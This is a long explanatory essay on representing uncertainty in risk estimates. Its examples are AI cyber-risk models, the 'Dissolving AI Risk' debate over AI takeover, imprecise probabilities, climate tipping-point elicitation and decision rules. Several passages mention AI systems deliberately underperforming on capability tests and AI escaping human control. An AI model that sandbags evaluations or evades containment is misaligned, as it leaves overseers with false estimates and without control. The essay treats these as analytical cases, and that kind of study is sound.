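Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time". They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attack steps to defend first. That is reasonable within the ransomware scenario, but comparisons between scenarios depend on the simulated experts, which the team could check against a human panel only once.

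### Why the estimated risk fell in two scenarios

The estimated risk rose between the baseline and the AI systems of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, which, taken literally, would mean that AI made those attackers less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one. Second, the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, although the team had shown them the baseline ranges. The baseline curves had long upper tails, and removing those lowers the mean.

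If a new panel in the running example kept all three medians but gave narrower ranges, with each 95th percentile at 2 times the median instead of 3.78 times, the mean for the scenario would fall from 2.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. Even if the new panel also thought that AI made the whole attack 50% more likely to succeed, the mean would be just under 2 in 10,000, still lower than before.

The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered these attackers. The baseline came from historical data that one specialist reviewed, while the later figures came from a language model, so the comparison reflects both a change in AI ability and a change in the source of the estimates. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking the same experts for both sets of ranges, or by reporting the change in the median alongside the change in the mean.

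### What the spread is good for

The spread of a curve matters when the decision-maker can learn more before choosing, or when the same uncertain rate applies again and again.

The safeguard from the previous section shows the value of learning more about the true rate. It costs 2 million dollars a year and prevents a loss of 10 billion dollars, so it saves money only if the true rate is above 2 in 10,000. The mean rate is high enough to make it worth buying, but the panel gives a 69% chance that the true rate is below 2 in 10,000 and the money is wasted.

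If a study could reveal the true rate in advance, the decision-maker would buy the safeguard only when it was worthwhile. The average yearly cost, counting both safeguards and attacks, would fall from 2 million dollars to about 1.1 million. The study would be worth up to about 900,000 dollars for each year the decision applies. If a panel were certain that the rate was 2.7 in 10,000, the study would be worth nothing.

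Having a curve for each factor can also help researchers decide which question to study first. Murray and colleagues fixed one factor at a time and measured how much the curve for total risk changed. Their four main factors (the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so research on any one of them would leave most of it in place.

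When the same unknown rate applies every year, the spread in its possible values affects the risk over many years. Suppose the yearly risk of an event is either 0 or 2%, with equal chances. For next year alone, this is equivalent to a known risk of 1%. Over 50 years, the known risk gives a 39.5% chance of at least one event (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The uncertain risk gives 31.8%, the average of no chance if the rate is 0 and a 63.6% chance if it is 2%.

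The expected number of events is the same for both risks, one every hundred years. With the uncertain risk, events come in clusters because they happen only if the rate is 2%. The chance of two or more events in 50 years is 13.2% for the uncertain risk and 8.9% for the known one. An analyst who used only the mean in a 50-year calculation would overstate the chance of at least one event and understate the chance of two or more.

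In the running example, the rates are so low that this hardly matters for a single system. But if 20 systems shared the same unknown rate and each ran for 50 years, the chance of at least one successful attack over those 1,000 system-years would be about 17%, compared with 23% if the rate were known to be 2.7 in 10,000.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, the pseudonymous writer Froolow argued that an AI catastrophe looks much less likely when uncertainty is taken into account. The catastrophe in question is AI systems escaping human control and permanently disempowering humanity. Froolow replaced the single numbers in Carlsmith's chain of six premises with the answers of 42 readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic.

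The simulation builds 5,000 imaginary forecasts. For each one, it picks one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplies the answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to study why humanity has found no signs of other civilisations.

Calculating the risk from the survey without accounting for uncertainty gives 18.7%. In the simulation, about half of the forecasts are below 3%, and about 5% are at 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, and its summary includes the phrase "means are misleading".

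The forecasts cluster at the low end because one low answer greatly reduces the product, and no later answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean of odds, not the ordinary mean or the median. Froolow turns each forecast p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Low forecasts have much more influence on this average than on an ordinary one. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1%. Froolow puts the ordinary mean of the simulated forecasts at perhaps 15%, close to the Future Fund's estimate, so most of the drop to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

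*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replies to this argument with an interactive model built in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating probability models. The model starts with Carlsmith's six estimates and gradually adds uncertainty around each one. As the uncertainty grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. The reason is a rearrangement of the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

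E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean. If the estimates are independent, their covariance is zero, so adding uncertainty while keeping each estimate's mean fixed does not change the mean of their product. (In the Analytica model the mean falls very slightly, because the program fixes each estimate's median instead of its mean.) The probability of a one-off event is the mean of the distribution, as Howard argued for nuclear plants, so the fall in the median does not make the catastrophe less likely.

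The article also points out that the effect reverses if the analyst models the steps needed to avoid a catastrophe instead of the steps that cause it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the median risk is 9% and the mean is 25%. If *avoiding* the catastrophe requires two things with the same uncertain probabilities, the median chance of safety is 9%, so the median risk is 91% and the mean risk is 75%. If each probability were known to be 50%, the two risks would be 25% and 75%, so the uncertainty lowers the first median and raises the second without changing either mean.

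This is a serious problem for the headline figure, which comes from a chain of premises that must all be true for a catastrophe to occur. Critics of such conjunctive models argue that AI could cause a catastrophe by many routes, so a single chain misses some and biases the estimate downwards. Others think that safety needs several things to go right. The Analytica article treats the choice between the two structures as a further uncertainty. Froolow accepts that the results hold only under specific structural assumptions, and reports finding only one usable model of the problem. Merging some of Carlsmith's premises to leave four made very low forecasts less common but barely changed the 1.6%.

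The simulation's results also depend on how it mixes respondents' answers. It takes each answer from a randomly chosen person, whereas the SaferAI program keeps each expert's answers together. Someone who thinks controlling AI is hard will probably give high answers to several questions, and mixing people separates those answers. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" when answers to different questions are correlated.

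Something similar happens when the Analytica model uses the views of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The article gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. But when the model builds a curve from the spread of their answers to each question, treating the questions as independent, half of the curve's probability is below 1%.

The essay concludes that we probably "live in a world" with a risk below 3%. But the chance of a single unprecedented catastrophe is a degree of belief, unlike a ransomware gang's success rate, so a curve over survey answers shows how people disagree, not how many possible worlds are safe. The author partly accepts this, describing the 1.6% as a community's belief, adjusted for uncertainty.

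The calculation that inspired the essay does not have this problem. It estimated the chance that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, which depends on the lower part of the curve and so does change with uncertainty about their number. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilisations or none, you could not tell from the average of five billion that there was a 50% chance of none.

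Froolow makes a stronger case that funders should pay for research into whether the risk is high or low, and this case doesn't depend on the average risk being 1.6%. A wide curve means that new evidence could move the estimate a long way, and a high risk calls for different policies than a low one. The simulation also suggests what to study, since the answers that best separated low forecasts from high ones were about whether humans could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

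### What the curves leave out

A distribution shows only the uncertainty the analyst put into the model. The SaferAI models, for example, probably understate extreme losses. Few people can allow for a rare, enormous attack when they estimate average damage, and a PERT curve gives no probability to values above its maximum. The damage from cyberattacks probably has a fat tail, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately.

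Risk analysts often add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm occurs by a route missing from the model. The SaferAI team sets this term to zero for simplicity. It also chose mostly scenarios with a historical record, and says that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. The nine curves do not add up to a total for cyber risk, since each describes a narrow case.

Some omissions raise the risk estimate instead. Murray and colleagues leave out most of the ways defenders might respond, including by using AI themselves. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, reasoning that determined attackers could get round the safeguards of 2025. If safeguards held, the added risk would be lower.

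The models use test scores to represent what an AI system can do, so an error in the scores can affect every scenario at once. If the testers failed to bring out the system's full ability, or if the system deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on those scores would be too low. More draws would not reveal this, because each draw uses the same scores. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in the model.

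In the running example, suppose the panel thought there was a 5% chance that the model left out an easier route that would add one successful attack every 100 years on average. The median would barely change, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000. The mean would rise from 2.7 to 7.7 in 10,000, and the 95th percentile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. But nobody can derive the 5% from the experts' ranges for the known steps. Someone would have to judge how likely it is that the panel had overlooked something, and experts may have no sound basis for a precise answer.

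## Intervals and sets of probabilities for deep uncertainty

When experts have no sound basis for a precise probability, an analyst can publish a range instead. There are at least four kinds of range, and the same two end points mean something different in each.

### What a published range can mean

The SaferAI ranges are credible intervals, each covering the values that one expert thinks plausible for a quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute collected similar judgements in a survey about a laboratory trial. In the trial, Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues scored these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts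 Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a rule for quantile forecasts. A quantile is a value that the true answer has a stated chance of falling below, so two quantiles make a credible interval. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did.

The same survey also produced a different kind of range, which shows the spread between forecasters. It asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. A forecaster at either end may be quite sure of their answer. The upper end is not a limit on the risk, since a quarter of the group gave 1% or more.

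Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial results and each other's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed notably. Parry and colleagues attribute this to both kinds of information. To the extent that people simply moved towards the group, the range narrowed without new evidence about outbreaks.

A range can also show sampling error. The memo on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The memo's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. Like the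 interval in the MIT-led Delphi study, it reflects panel size as well as the spread of answers.

Sampling error also does not capture any mistake that most of the panel shares. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Drawing new panels from the same pool would not have revealed that error.

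The fourth kind of range is a set of probabilities with no weights inside it.

| Kind of range | What it covers | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's credible interval | The values the expert thinks plausible for a quantity | Better evidence about the quantity |
| Spread between experts | The answers of part of the panel, such as the middle half | Experts moving closer together, for good or bad reasons |
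| Sampling error | The medians or means that similar panels might give | A larger panel |
| Set of probabilities | Every probability that the evidence does not rule out | Evidence that rules some of them out |

### Credal sets and betting prices

The idea of representing a belief by a set of probabilities owes much to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) cites Levi's 1980 work for credal sets and Walley's 1991 book for lower and upper probabilities.

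A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, in the definition that Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, use. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. For an event A, the lower probability is the smallest that any member of the set gives to A, and the upper probability is the largest:

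lower probability of A = minimum of P(A) over every P in the set

upper probability of A = maximum of P(A) over every P in the set = 1 − lower probability of "not A"

Suppose the panel in the running example accepts the curves for the three factors but cannot say how strongly the factors are correlated. The mean is 2.7 successful attacks per 10,000 years if the factors are independent and 19 if they are fully dependent. If the panel does not favour any correlation from 0 to 1 over another, its lower probability of a successful attack next year is 2.7 in 10,000 and its upper probability is 19 in 10,000.

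Walley interpreted these two numbers as prices. Imagine a ticket that pays 10,000 dollars if an attack succeeds next year. Someone who puts the probability at exactly 2.7 in 10,000 and values money in proportion to its amount will buy the ticket for anything less than 2.70 dollars and sell it for anything more. The panel will buy below 2.70 dollars, sell above 19 dollars, and do neither at prices in between. A person with a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 will not trade at any price, which is how the theory represents complete ignorance.

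A distribution over the probability can't produce this gap between prices. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, point out that someone with a distribution bets according to its mean, whatever its width. If the panel thought every probability from 2.7 to 19 in 10,000 equally plausible, it would have a single price of about 11 dollars. Having no view about where the probability lies in that range therefore differs from thinking all values in it equally likely, even though a report could print the same range for both.

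### The argument from thin evidence

The philosopher James Joyce defended imprecise probabilities in 2010, arguing that evidence can be too thin to fix one number. A single probability of 50% can reflect either ignorance or good evidence of an even chance. Someone might give 50% both to heads on a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a claim in a field they know nothing about. Chau and colleagues, following Walley, describe this as a failure to separate indifference from ignorance.

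They also object to the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Under that rule, anyone with little confidence that an attack will happen must be highly confident that it won't. Lower probabilities do not have to add up to 1. The panel's lower probability is 2.7 in 10,000 for a successful attack and 9,981 in 10,000 for no successful attack. The panel does not assign the remaining 16.3 in 10,000 to either outcome.

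If experts represent ignorance by spreading their probability evenly, the result depends on which quantity they spread it over. Suppose they know only that the average wait between successful attacks of some type is between 10 and 1,000 years. Spreading probability evenly over the wait gives a 9% chance that it is less than 100 years. The same limits can be expressed as a yearly rate between 0.001 and 0.1, and spreading probability evenly over the rate gives a 91% chance that it is above 0.01, which is the same as a wait of less than 100 years. Nothing in the evidence favours either calculation. A credal set that contains every distribution between the two limits avoids the choice, but it allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the wait is less than 100 years.

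Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue more generally that one distribution cannot fully express ignorance. In their example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. They are writing about how machine-learning systems should represent their own uncertainty, but a panel judging an unprecedented attack is in a similar position. They accept that distributions over distributions could capture some of this ignorance, and object mainly to the computing required.

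Critics of imprecise probability ask why the ends of the range should be any easier to justify than a single number. If the evidence can't settle whether the probability is 5 or 6 in 10,000, it probably can't settle whether the upper probability is 19 or 20 in 10,000. The best answer is that the ends record what an expert would rule out. An expert may have good grounds for rejecting 50% but none for choosing between 1% and 5%. The ends are still partly arbitrary, so a report should not print them to several digits.

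### Probability boxes

An expert may be unsure about a whole probability distribution as well as about a single probability. A probability box represents this uncertainty by setting a lower and an upper limit on the cumulative curve, which gives the probability that a quantity is no higher than each value. The set includes every cumulative curve that fits between the limits.

A box can show how much of a distribution came from the analyst rather than the experts. Suppose the panel in the running example had given only a 5th percentile of 0.53%, a median of 2% and a 95th percentile of 7.56% for the success rate at step one. Because 1% lies between the 5th percentile and the median, the chance that the true success rate is below 1% could be anywhere between 5% and 50%. The lognormal curve puts it at 20%, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve, which the analyst chose.

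The box also limits the mean to between 1.5% and 9.3%. The mean is lowest when each slice of probability is at the bottom of its range, with 5% at 0, 45% at 0.53%, 45% at 2% and 5% at 7.56%. It is highest when each slice is at the top of its range, with 5% at 0.53%, 45% at 2%, 45% at 7.56% and 5% at 100%. The lognormal curve gives a mean of 2.8%.

More than half of the 9.3% upper limit on the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the panel said only that the values are above 7.56%. To tighten the limit, an analyst could ask the experts for the highest success rate they can imagine, which would help more than refining the median. Asking for a maximum is essential for attempts per year, because that number has no natural maximum and the panel's three percentiles therefore put no upper limit on its mean.

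Boxes can also represent unknown dependence. If the panel accepts the three lognormal curves and allows any correlation from 0 to 1, the chance that the true rate of successful attacks exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year is between 5% and 17%, and so is the chance that it is below 1 in 100,000. The two sides of the box meet at 1 in 10,000 because that is the median for every correlation.

### Multiplying the ends of 90% ranges

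An analyst who has a 90% range for each factor might skip the simulation and multiply the ends. For the running example, this gives:

lower end: 0.0265 × 0.0053 × 0.0132 = about 1.9 in a million

upper end: 0.378 × 0.0756 × 0.189 = about 5.4 in 1,000

The upper end is about 2,900 times the lower end, compared with 100 times in the simulated 90% interval, which runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

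The multiplied range is wider because its ends combine the lowest values of all three factors and the highest values of all three. When factors are independent, a high value of one usually comes with a middling or low value of another, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the ends adds the widths of the three ranges, which makes the result three times as wide as one of them, while the simulated interval is only √3 (about 1.7) times as wide.

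The probability that the multiplied range contains the true rate depends on how the three factors are related, so the range is not in general a 90% interval. The probability is 99.6% if the factors are independent. It is exactly 90% if they are fully dependent, because all three then reach their 95th percentiles together. If the dependence could take any form, the analyst can guarantee only a probability of at least 70%, because each factor has a 10% chance of lying outside its range, and the chance that at least one does could be as high as 30%.

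Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives correct bounds when the ends are firm limits. If there were certainly between 0.0265 and 0.378 attempts a year, and each step's success rate were certainly within its range, the rate of successful attacks would certainly lie between the two products, however these quantities depended on one another. The method therefore suits sets of probabilities, where the expert has ruled out everything beyond the ends, but it misrepresents credible intervals, where the expert has left a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside.

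### Asking climate scientists for lower and upper probabilities

Kriegler and colleagues asked experts directly for lower and upper probabilities of large and possibly irreversible changes in the climate, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Data and models provided little evidence about how likely these changes were. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists filled in an interactive questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities.

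The paper concentrates on five events:

- a near-shutdown of part of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation
- a largely ice-free Greenland
- the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions, a warming of the tropical Pacific

The team defined the final state of each event precisely. Because ice sheets take centuries to melt, the team asked experts for the probability that warming would start the change or make it inevitable under three global temperature paths up to 2200.

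Each expert first said whether the event was more likely to happen or not. They then picked out the labels that did not fit their belief from a list of verbal probabilities, and finally gave a cautious lower and upper limit. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. The experts were ruling out numbers that did not fit their belief, instead of giving the number that described it best, as in most elicitations.

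Asking people about a disaster can make them think it more likely. Kriegler and colleagues hoped that intervals would reduce this bias, because an expert could express concern with a high upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. Many experts did so, and the lower probability was zero in 71% of cases for the lowest warming path, 33% for the middle path and 10% for the highest. This pattern is consistent with less bias, but doesn't prove it without a comparison group that gave single numbers.

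A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and several covered nearly all of it. Experts could also decline to give a probability for an event, which they did in 21% of responses. Even so, for warming of more than 4 °C above the level of 2000, most experts set the lower bound for each of the five events above 10%. For Greenland and the Amazon, most set it above 50%. Kriegler and colleagues concluded that wide disagreement about an event does not mean the event is unlikely.

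The scientists volunteered, so people already worried about these events may have been more likely to take part. Their answers also reflect the climate science of 2006, so the study is now more useful as a test of the method than as a source of probabilities.

### Combining the intervals

Combining a panel's intervals requires a rule. If three experts give 0–40%, 10–50% and 50–90%, no probability lies in all three intervals, because the third starts above the end of the first. A range that covers all three runs from 0 to 90%, which gives little information.

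Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately, which here gives 20% to 60%. The result contains every average you could get by picking one probability from each expert's interval. Kriegler and colleagues compared several rules and found this one the least sensitive to outlying answers. For each event, they combined only the intervals from the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about it.

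An ordinary average weights every expert equally, which is also a precise assumption that the evidence may not support. The team therefore repeated the calculation, letting each weight vary by up to 100% in either direction and choosing weights separately to minimize the lower end and maximize the upper end. With three experts, each weight can then range from zero to two-thirds. The lower end falls to 3%, with two-thirds of the weight on the first expert and one-third on the second, and the upper end rises to 77%, with two-thirds on the third and one-third on the second.

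The team then calculated the probability that warming would trigger at least one of the five events, taking into account the experts' estimates of how much one event would raise or lower the probability of another. The lower probabilities were as follows.

| Warming by 2200, relative to 2000 | Equal weights | Weights free to vary by up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
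| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper probability was 1 in every case except one, where it was 0.86. The paper's abstract gives the cautious figures, 0.16 and 0.56, as lower bounds. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release, *The odds of tipping* (2009), reported the first as a "one in six chance" that at least one element would tip, but the scientists' answers were consistent with any probability from one in six to certainty.

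Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, combined the same intervals using the Steiner point, which selects a kind of centre of a set. Such a rule gives decision-makers the single number they often want, but it discards the width that the experts were invited to express.

The climate study was useful because its lower probabilities were high enough to show that the events were not remote, so its uninformative upper limit mattered little. AI harms may well produce the opposite pattern. Few experts could rule out a yearly probability close to zero for an attack that has never happened, so an interval would be useful only if its upper limit were informative. But that limit is hard to lower when evidence is scarce.

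### Bands and sets in AI risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. The method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear plant or spacecraft will fail. The assessor traces a path from a feature of the AI system to a harm in society, places the harm's likelihood and severity in bands, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues describe the scheme as a matrix with ten levels of risk. It splits the probability of a harmful scenario into the probabilities that the AI system has the capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows.

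Wisakanto and colleagues argue that there is too little data on novel or very rare harms to support precise probabilities, but that bands still allow reasoned analysis. They compare the bands to probability bounds analysis, a family of methods for calculating with intervals and probability boxes.

The comparison holds only if an assessor who chooses a band means to rule out everything outside it. Otherwise the band is a rounded point estimate. In the running example, with bands divided at powers of ten, the mean of 2.7 in 10,000 falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the 90% credible interval also covers all of the band below. An assessor who reported only the mean's band would avoid false precision but hide that the true rate is as likely as not to be in a lower band. If the assessor did treat the bands as limits, multiplying three factors, each given as one band, would produce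 a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

Credal sets also appear in the theory of AI regulation. Singh and colleagues study a regulator who can't see inside companies' AI systems and must design licences that only compliant companies will find worth buying. They prove that such a scheme exists only if the test results that non-compliant systems would generate form a credal set. If the set were not convex, a company could switch at random between two non-compliant systems and produce results that pass. Because this set describes how systems behave under testing, the proof does not show how to report experts' beliefs about harm.

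Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities for the SaferAI models. They write that these methods "cleanly represent interval-valued beliefs" but that calculating with them and comparing models "can be computationally demanding". They instead chose Bayesian networks, which link events in a diagram and attach ordinary probabilities to the links.

The extra computation is a weak objection to using intervals in models as simple as theirs. A rise in any one factor raises the estimated risk, so an analyst could find the lowest and highest values by running the model twice, first with every factor at its lower limit and then with every factor at its upper limit. The calculation becomes hard when the dependence between factors is also uncertain, or when an analyst wants to update the whole set of probabilities on new evidence.

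The width of the intervals is probably the bigger obstacle. The SaferAI ransomware scenario has ten factors. If each were as uncertain as the factors in the running example, and all were independent, the upper end of the simulated 90% interval would be about 4,500 times the lower end. If the analyst instead treated the ten ranges as firm limits and multiplied the lower ends together and the upper ends together, the upper end of the result would be about 350 billion times the lower end.

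## Can imprecise probabilities be updated, scored and acted on?

A regulator who receives a set of probabilities must use it to choose between options, the panel must revise it when evidence arrives, and an analyst may later want to check how good it was. With single probabilities, people maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and grade forecasts with a scoring rule. Critics of imprecise probabilities argue that sets lack a satisfactory method for each of these tasks.

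### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes the best-known argument about choice. In his opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and an onlooker has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. No single number seems right, so the onlooker might settle on a range such as 10% to 80%.

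Suppose someone holds that range for a claim H, cares only about money, and values it in proportion to its amount. A bookmaker tells them in advance about two bets:

- Bet A wins 15 dollars if H is false and loses 10 dollars if H is true.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 dollars if H is false.

The bookmaker offers Bet A, waits for an answer, and immediately offers Bet B. Nothing happens in between to change anyone's opinion of H. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5 dollars whether or not H is true, so refusing both is a mistake.

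Someone who acts on a single probability p would accept at least one of the bets. The expected gain from Bet A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60%, and the expected gain from Bet B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40%. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. For someone with the range, the expected gain runs from −5 to 12.50 dollars for Bet A and from −7.50 to 10 dollars for Bet B. Each bet therefore seems optional, but a person who declines both gives up a sure 5 dollars.

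Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but they would then value a ticket paying 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars. It's odd for evidence that is too thin to fix a probability to fix an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, so that they would accept Bet B. Elga replies that on this view, putting on a rain poncho could oblige someone to become more confident that it will rain.

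The person could also plan to accept Bet B if they refuse Bet A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same payoffs whether she has just refused Bet A or never heard of it, so he sees no reason why she must accept it only in the first case. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has sharp probabilities. Even if he is right, two experts with the same evidence could reasonably hold different sharp probabilities.

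### Three rules for choosing with a set

Defenders of imprecise probabilities have proposed several decision rules. Three of them work as follows.

- Worst-case expected value: find each option's lowest expected value across the set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.
- E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed: an option is permissible if at least one probability in the set gives it the highest expected value.
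- Interval dominance: rule out an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.

The verdict on Elga's bets depends on whether the person judges each bet separately or compares the four possible plans (neither bet, A only, B only, or both).

| Rule | Each bet judged separately | Four plans compared |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | Refuse both | Take both |
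| E-admissibility | May refuse both | May take A, B or both |
| Interval dominance | May refuse both | May take A, B or both |

A person who compares the plans under any of the three rules will not refuse both bets, because taking both is worth 5 dollars at every probability in the range.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule and knows that Bet B is coming gets the same result without committing to a plan. If they have accepted Bet A, they will accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee a gain of 5 dollars. If they have refused Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too, because its worst-case value is −7.50 dollars. Their choice about Bet A is therefore between 5 dollars and nothing, so they accept it. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes his criticism for this reason.

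The other two rules allow a person who has refused Bet A to refuse Bet B as well. Levi accepted this consequence and thought it wrong to require someone to act on the same probability in two separate choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established his case about sequential choice.

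Elga's bets are probably a smaller problem for a regulator than for his perfectly rational reasoner. A regulator who knows that two related decisions are coming can compare the combinations of choices. The harder problem is that a range may not settle an ordinary decision.

In the running example, the panel's lower and upper probabilities were 2.7 and 19 in 10,000. If a successful attack costs 10 billion dollars, the expected annual loss is between 2.7 million and 19 million dollars. Under all three rules, a safeguard that prevents the attack is worth buying at 2 million dollars a year and not worth buying at 25 million. At 10 million, buying is better under some probabilities in the set and worse under others. The worst-case rule favours buying, because 10 million is less than the highest expected loss of 19 million. The other two rules allow either choice.

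Here the worst-case rule leads to the same choice as a single probability of 19 in 10,000, and the lower probability has no effect. This suits a cautious regulator, but a report should make clear that the upper probability determines the decision. The lower probability matters for other choices, as it does for the buyer of Walley's ticket.

### When evidence widens a belief

New evidence usually makes people more certain, but with imprecise probabilities it can make them less certain. Roger White gives an example in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Suppose you know nothing about whether some claim is true, so your probability for it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. You can't tell which side is heads.

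Before the toss, your probability of heads is one half. The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the claim is true, and tails if it is false. Suppose one member of your set gives the claim a probability x. By Bayes' rule:

P(heads, given that the claim shows) = (½ × x) / (½ × x + ½ × (1 − x)) = x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can your new probability of heads. If the denial had landed face up, that probability would have been 1 − x, which also covers the whole range. Your range of probabilities for heads widens whichever result you see, an effect statisticians call dilation.

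White thought this absurd. You know the coin is fair, and you know before the toss that you will soon have no idea whether it landed heads. If you can foresee what opinion it will be reasonable to hold later, it seems you should hold it now. He took the example as a reason to give the claim a probability of one half, which keeps the probability of heads at one half throughout.

Joyce replied that the toss does provide evidence about the coin, but what that evidence means depends on a claim you know nothing about. Before the toss, every probability function in your set assigns one half to heads. A function that assigns 20% to the claim then moves to 20% for heads if the claim shows and to 80% if the denial shows. These results are equally likely, so the average is still one half. You can foresee that your range will widen, but not in which direction any function will move. White's alternative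 also has a problem, because spreading probability evenly gives different answers for different descriptions of the same ignorance, as in the example of waiting times and yearly rates.

A similar problem could arise when testers examine an AI system. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous skill. A system without the skill always fails the test, and a system with it may deliberately fail. If d is the probability that a skilled system hides its skill, the probability that the system has the skill after a failed test is d/(1 + d). If the panel knows nothing about d, a failed test widens its probability from exactly 50% to a range of 0 to 50%. This is not full dilation, because a pass would show that the system has the skill.

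### Paying not to know

Dilation can make information seem harmful. Elga notes in a correction that someone who follows the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, a result he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld.

For example, suppose a ticket costs 4 dollars and pays 10 dollars if White's coin landed heads. Someone who hasn't seen the coin has an expected gain of 1 dollar, so they buy the ticket. Once they see the coin, the probability of heads could be 0, so the worst-case expected value is a loss of 4 dollars and they refuse. They would therefore pay up to a dollar to choose without looking.

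*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses an update rule designed to avoid such reversals. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice under sets of hypotheses that also uses worst-case expected values. Ordinary updating discards outcomes that the evidence has ruled out, while the infra-Bayesian update still adds in the value that the person's policy would have had in those outcomes.

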